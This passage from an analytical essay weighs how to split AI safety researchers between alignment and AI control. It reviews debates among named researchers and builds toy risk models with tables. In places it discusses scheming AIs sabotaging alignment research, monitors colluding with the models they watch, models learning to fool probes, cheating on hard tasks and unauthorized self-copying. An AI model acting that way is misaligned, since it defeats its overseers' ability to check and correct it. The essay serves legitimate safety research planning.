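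This is strong evidence that AI can already do useful alignment research when success is easy to score. It is much weaker evidence against Wentworth, whose argument is about a problem with no such score. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), agrees that work people can only evaluate by thinking about it will be harder to automate. But he expects automated experiments to help with that too, because AI agents could run a huge number of tests on the methods people use to check AI work.

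Wei Dai had raised a similar worry with Xu. Dai argued that people could not trust an unaligned AI to solve the philosophically confusing parts of alignment, and that labs would probably use their controlled AIs to control still stronger ones. Greenblatt replied that philosophical problems don't block a lot of useful alignment work, and that people might need to check only a small part of an AI's output. Greenblatt saw the aim as an AI trustworthy enough to take over decisions about later systems, and thought that huge amounts of ordinary empirical work by AIs might reduce the risk of failure by a factor of four.

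Wentworth's case also gives little support to most current empirical alignment work, which Wentworth thinks would fail to generalize even across fairly small changes in AI, let alone to superintelligence. Moving a control researcher to work on reward models would then do little about the main danger. Even a model that sincerely tries to help can be wrong about a hard problem. If Wentworth is right, the greatest need is for better ways to judge alignment research, and the usual ratio doesn't show how many people work on that.

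### Shlegeris's reply

Buck Shlegeris thought Wentworth's essay described the limits of control fairly but was a very unconvincing argument for giving control less than about 20% of all safety research. Preventing an early AI from escaping or sabotaging research on a massive scale seemed robustly good to him, because either would make everything afterwards harder. He said control also includes getting useful research out of an AI that is working against its developers, though Redwood had mostly studied how to prevent sudden catastrophes.

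The *Diffuse AI Control* study on Anthropic's blog has since examined training that might stop a scheming AI from deliberately doing poor alignment research. This covers part of Wentworth's concern, but not bad work by an AI that is trying its best. Shlegeris also supports research on that problem, but doesn't classify it as control.

Eight months after the exchange with Shlegeris, Wentworth wrote that the two had found their main disagreement but had not debated it. Wentworth expects scheming by early AI to be unlikely or easy to fix compared with the other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite. Shlegeris had acknowledged that he had never justified a detailed estimate of how important early scheming is, so the 20% is also a judgement.

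A commenter tried to settle the matter with a model in which the early stage carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and the later stage a 99% risk. A billion dollars spent on control lowers the early risk to 5%, and a billion spent on alignment lowers the later risk to 98%. The chance of surviving both stages is 0.9% with neither investment, 0.95% with the control spending, and 1.8% with the alignment spending.

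The commenter concluded that both were well worth funding, so the model was not really a case against control research. That is true if money is plentiful, but if there is only one billion dollars to spend, alignment adds 18 times as much as control to the chance of survival. This result depends heavily on the assumed 99% risk at the later stage. If that risk were 50% and a billion dollars of alignment research still doubled the odds of survival, alignment would add 15 percentage points and control 2.5. If both stages carried a 10% risk and the same money halved the risk at either stage, the two would be equally valuable.

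### The control window and the case for 8:1

The July 2026 forum post favours eight alignment researchers for every control researcher. Its author starts from one of the main hopes for control, that a lab can get useful alignment work out of an AI that would otherwise take over. A lab can do this only within the control window, the range of capability in which a model could take over without control measures but not with them.

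The author illustrates this with a made-up scale of intelligence. Without any control research, the weakest AI that could take over scores 200. Basic control measures raise that threshold to 225, so the window is 25 points wide. More control research might widen it, but the author expects this to be difficult because researchers would then be trying to restrain even more capable AIs. Better monitors may not solve the problem, since a capable monitor could collude with the model it watches.

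The author thinks alignment is a less adversarial problem than control, because alignment researchers work on data and training algorithms, which don't search for ways to defeat their methods. The difficulty of alignment should therefore grow more slowly than the AI's abilities. The author also thinks that learning from human text leaves a model fairly easy to align, and that erasing this would take a lot of reinforcement learning. Alignment should therefore keep working at higher capabilities than control, when an AI's help with research is more valuable.

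The final ratio of alignment to control rests on two guesses. The author judges control to be about a quarter as impactful as alignment and expects it to run out of good ideas about twice as fast. If, for illustration, a field's marginal value falls in inverse proportion to its size, multiplying the two guesses gives 8:1. Halving either guess gives 4:1, close to the 4.5:1 the author estimates for established organisations today. The author does not consider a twofold error serious.

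How much work a lab can do inside the window depends on how fast capability grows, not just on how much capability the window spans. A 25-point window lasts five months if models gain 5 points a month, but only about two weeks if they gain 50. A lab that stopped increasing capability inside the window could stay there much longer, with many AI agents working on alignment. Control may therefore be worth considerably more to a lab willing to slow down.

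Greenblatt's plan depends on using this period well. Greenblatt hopes to use controlled AIs to develop successors that people can trust, then hand the remaining safety work over to those successors. A longer version of the discussion under *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control* describes three levels of AI. The first matches a competent software engineer and speeds up research and development tenfold. The second outperforms top human scientists at nearly everything. The third is slightly smarter than any human, and Greenblatt expects control to be failing by then unless it proves quite easy or labs do it very well.

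*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* recommends using limited time differently. It considers pausing when developers might not be able to control smarter AIs, but concludes that global risk is probably lower if they accept some risk of losing control earlier and save more time for making the handoff safe. This supports the July post's view that work at higher capabilities is more valuable. Control before then may still be important, since the risk is easier to accept when safeguards keep it small.

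### Why others prefer a lower ratio

One person who replied to the July post agreed that alignment should have significantly more people than control, but suggested three to four times as many instead of eight. They thought the post had underestimated how hard labs can make it for AIs to undermine control. An AI running unmonitored inside a company could plan for a long time and sabotage later systems, but preventing this seemed fairly tractable to them. Labs can deny a model the chance to think in secret, and can block or examine suspicious actions.

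Another reply argued for a ratio of two or three to one, because control also helps with imperfectly aligned models. In its example, a model cheats in 10% of difficult cases, and monitoring reduces this to 2%. Such cheating is hard to spot in alignment experiments, among other tasks, so better control could make those experiments more reliable.

The best reply is that control becomes useful before the July post's window begins. An AI too weak to take over the world may still be able to sabotage alignment research or run copies of itself without permission. The models in the 2026 incidents were far too weak to take over, and safeguards could have prevented much of the harm. If an early model could corrupt the training of its successors, stopping it would affect risk long afterwards. The 25 points in the post's example include none of this value.

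A fourth reply questioned whether alignment would last longer than control. Training optimizes directly for the properties alignment researchers want, so it can exploit any mistake in how they specify them. If researchers keep an internal detector out of training, training doesn't optimize against it, and the model has to fool it by observing itself. The commenter therefore expected a period in which alignment had failed but control still worked. The probe experiments described earlier support part of this argument, because models soon learned to satisfy fixed probes used in training. But a model might learn to fool a detector it never trained against, so the length of that period is unknown.

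The replies give good reasons to think that 8:1 undervalues control. They give much less reason to choose 3:1 over 4:1, because none of their authors calculates the ratio.

### What the ratios mean in people

The table applies each ratio to the July post's two headcounts: 180 alignment and 40 control researchers at established organisations, and 300 and 100 in the wider community. It assumes that the total in each headcount stays fixed.

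| Alignment researchers per control researcher (illustration) | Moves from 180 and 40 | Moves from 300 and 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 to alignment | 56 to alignment |
| 4 | 4 to control | 20 to alignment |
| 3 | 15 to control | None |
| 2 | 33 to control | 33 to control |
| 1 | 70 to control | 100 to control |

At established organisations, the difference between an 8:1 and a 4:1 ratio of alignment to control researchers is only about 20 people. That is less than a tenth of the 220 researchers, but nearly half of those now working on control. An even split would move 39% of the alignment researchers to control. Whether the 4:1 proposal shifts people towards control research or away from it depends on who is counted, so anyone who advocates a ratio should specify whom it covers.

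The July post favours drawing people from fields such as interpretability, not from control. If control stays at 40 researchers, an 8:1 ratio of alignment to control would require 320 alignment researchers, 140 more than now. Those 140 would be about a quarter of the 530 people at established organisations who work in neither field. In the wider community, the same ratio would require 500 more people in alignment, about 45% of everyone outside the two fields.

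This makes 8:1 a much larger proposal than moving 16 people suggests. To justify it, the author would need to show that those 140 people would do more good in alignment than in their present fields, which comparing alignment with control can't establish. Some of them also work on interpretability that already helps alignment, so part of the change could just be relabeling existing work.

Shlegeris's 20% is a share of all 750 people, not just the 220 working on control or alignment. It would put 150 people on control, nearly four times the current 40. If alignment stayed at 180, the ratio of alignment to control researchers would be 1.2:1. Shlegeris was rejecting an argument for a smaller share, not setting a hiring target. But a funder who read the 20% as a share of the two fields alone would end up with only 44 control researchers.

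### A simple model of the best ratio

A simple model, offered here as an illustration, can show which disagreements affect the ratio. Let *a* be alignment effort and *c* be control effort, and suppose that

risk = K·a^(−α)·c^(−β) + U·a^(−γ)

The first term, X, is the risk that either control or alignment work can reduce. The second term, Y, is the risk that control cannot reduce, such as the risk from Wentworth's slop or from a model too capable for any safeguard. K and U set the sizes of the two risks. The exponents α, β and γ measure how strongly each risk responds to effort. With an exponent of 0.5, for example, doubling the effort reduces the risk by about 29%.

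For a small increase in effort, alignment reduces total risk by (αX + γY)/a per unit, and control reduces it by βX/c per unit. If a + c is fixed, the best division makes these equal, which gives

a/c = α/β + (γ/β)·(Y/X)

Here X and Y are the risks that remain under the best division, which may differ from today's. If all three exponents are equal, the formula becomes a/c = 1 + Y/X. An even split is then best only if Y is zero, meaning control can help with all the risk the two fields address. An 8:1 ratio requires Y to be seven times X.

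The exponents matter too. The table shows how large Y would have to be to justify each ratio.

| Best ratio of alignment to control (illustration) | All exponents equal | Control's exponent twice the others | Control's exponent half the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:1 | Y = 7X | Y = 15X | Y = 3X |
| 4:1 | Y = 3X | Y = 7X | Y = X |
| 3:1 | Y = 2X | Y = 5X | Y = 0.5X |
| 2:1 | Y = X | Y = 3X | Y = 0 |
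| 1:1 | Y = 0 | Y = X | Not possible |

Xu's claim that control is more tractable fits the third column, where an even split is best if the two risks are equal. The July post's claim that ideas in control run out sooner fits the fourth, where an 8:1 split requires Y to be only three times X. So two people can agree on the risks but recommend very different ratios because they disagree about what extra researchers would accomplish.

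Wentworth's argument implies that Y is large, but this favours alignment only if alignment research reduces Y. Suppose Y is seven times X but responds only a quarter as strongly to alignment effort, with α and β equal. The best ratio of alignment to control effort is then 2.75:1, compared with 8:1 if Y responded as strongly as X. Given Wentworth's low opinion of most current alignment research, Y could well respond about this weakly.

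### Why the chance of scheming doesn't settle the ratio

The probability of scheming affects the best ratio only by changing Y/X. Suppose X is 3% and Y is 9% at the best division, so the best ratio is 4:1 with equal exponents. New evidence then halves the estimated probability of scheming. If Y consists entirely of honest mistakes, only X halves, so Y/X doubles and the best ratio rises to about 6:1 with exponents of 0.5. (It doesn't reach 7:1 because moving people also changes the risks.) If Y consists entirely of scheming by AIs too capable to control, both risks halve and the best ratio stays at 4:1.

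Published probabilities don't come close to settling the answer. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Greenblatt estimates a 35% chance of takeover by misaligned AI, or 50% when human power grabs and other catastrophes are included. The 35% figure is the better total to use here because risks that neither alignment nor control can reduce drop out of the formula.

As X rises across Wentworth's range, from 2% to 20%, Y falls from 33% to 15%. With equal exponents, the best ratio falls from 17.5:1 to 1.75:1. This combines estimates from two people who disagree, and neither made them for this purpose. Even so, ordinary estimates of risk are compatible with ratios of 8:1, 4:1 or 2:1. An even split would need a further reason, such as control being more tractable.

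A moderately wrong ratio of alignment to control researchers may do little harm. Suppose the exponents are all 0.5, X is now 4% and Y is 8%, so the total risk is 12%. For the 180 alignment and 40 control researchers at established organisations, the best ratio would then be about 3.3:1. Reaching it would move 12 people to control and reduce the total risk only to 11.9%. The risk would be 12.6% at 8:1 and 13.3% at 50/50. By comparison, if the alignment researchers became 10% more productive without anyone moving, the risk would fall to about 11.4%.

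These exact figures depend on invented inputs. But whatever the inputs, moving a few people gains very little near the best ratio, because one more person is worth nearly the same in either field. A lab with a ratio between 3:1 and 5:1 should probably worry more about choosing good projects and keeping its best researchers than about adjusting the ratio. A lab with almost nobody on control could reduce risk a lot by adding the first few people there.

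### Work that serves both, timing and outside funding

The model treats alignment and control work as separate, but even a small overlap can change the best ratio considerably. Suppose the best ratio without overlap is four alignment researchers to one control researcher, and each alignment researcher also does a tenth as much for control as a control researcher would. If the two risks stay in the same proportion, the best ratio rises to 8:1, because a large alignment field already supplies a good deal of control. The same spillover from control to alignment lowers the ratio only to 3.5:1, because there are far fewer control researchers. People who favor 8:1 and people who favor 4:1 could therefore agree about the risks and disagree only about how much the work overlaps.

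The model also assumes that control can't reduce Y, but the main hope for the control window is that controlled AIs will help solve alignment. Suppose control reduces Y a quarter as strongly as it reduces X, and all the other exponents are equal. With Y at seven times X, the best ratio of alignment to control drops from 8:1 to about 3:1. If people could reliably get good alignment research out of an untrusted AI, that would be a stronger argument for control than a higher estimate of early scheming.

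*AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* argues that the effect could also go the other way if control prevents useful warnings. In the same example, if control increased Y one-seventh as strongly as it reduced X, the two effects would cancel and another control researcher would add no net benefit. The case for disclosing near misses therefore also matters for this decision.

A fixed ratio also ignores timing. If a lab expects dangerously powerful AI within a year, much of the alignment research it starts today will finish too late. For example, if the exponents for alignment over that year are 0.1, control's is 0.5, and Y is three times X, the best ratio is 0.8:1. Someone with the same view of the risks who is choosing a subject for the next five years has a much stronger reason to choose alignment. This fits Greenblatt's limited claim about where a lab should put its stronger team.

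Labs could also shift the balance as AI agents take over more of the research. The July post gives a 55% chance that AIs will be relatively better at thinking of control ideas than alignment ideas. That is too close to even to justify moving people now, but it suggests that labs should compare how much agents help each field and revise the ratio as they learn more.

Finally, an outside funder should consider what the labs will do anyway. The July post's 8:1 covers labs and independent groups together, and its author notes that if the labs were at 16:1, people outside them should aim for about 5:1, assuming the two groups have similar output. The author had not accounted for labs' commercial reasons to fund alignment, and agreed that this mattered. An independent group might therefore be right to work mostly on control even if the field as a whole needed more alignment research. But labs also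 have their own reasons to fund control, so the funder has to look for projects they neglect, such as outside tests of their monitors or research on whether values generalize to rare, high-stakes situations.
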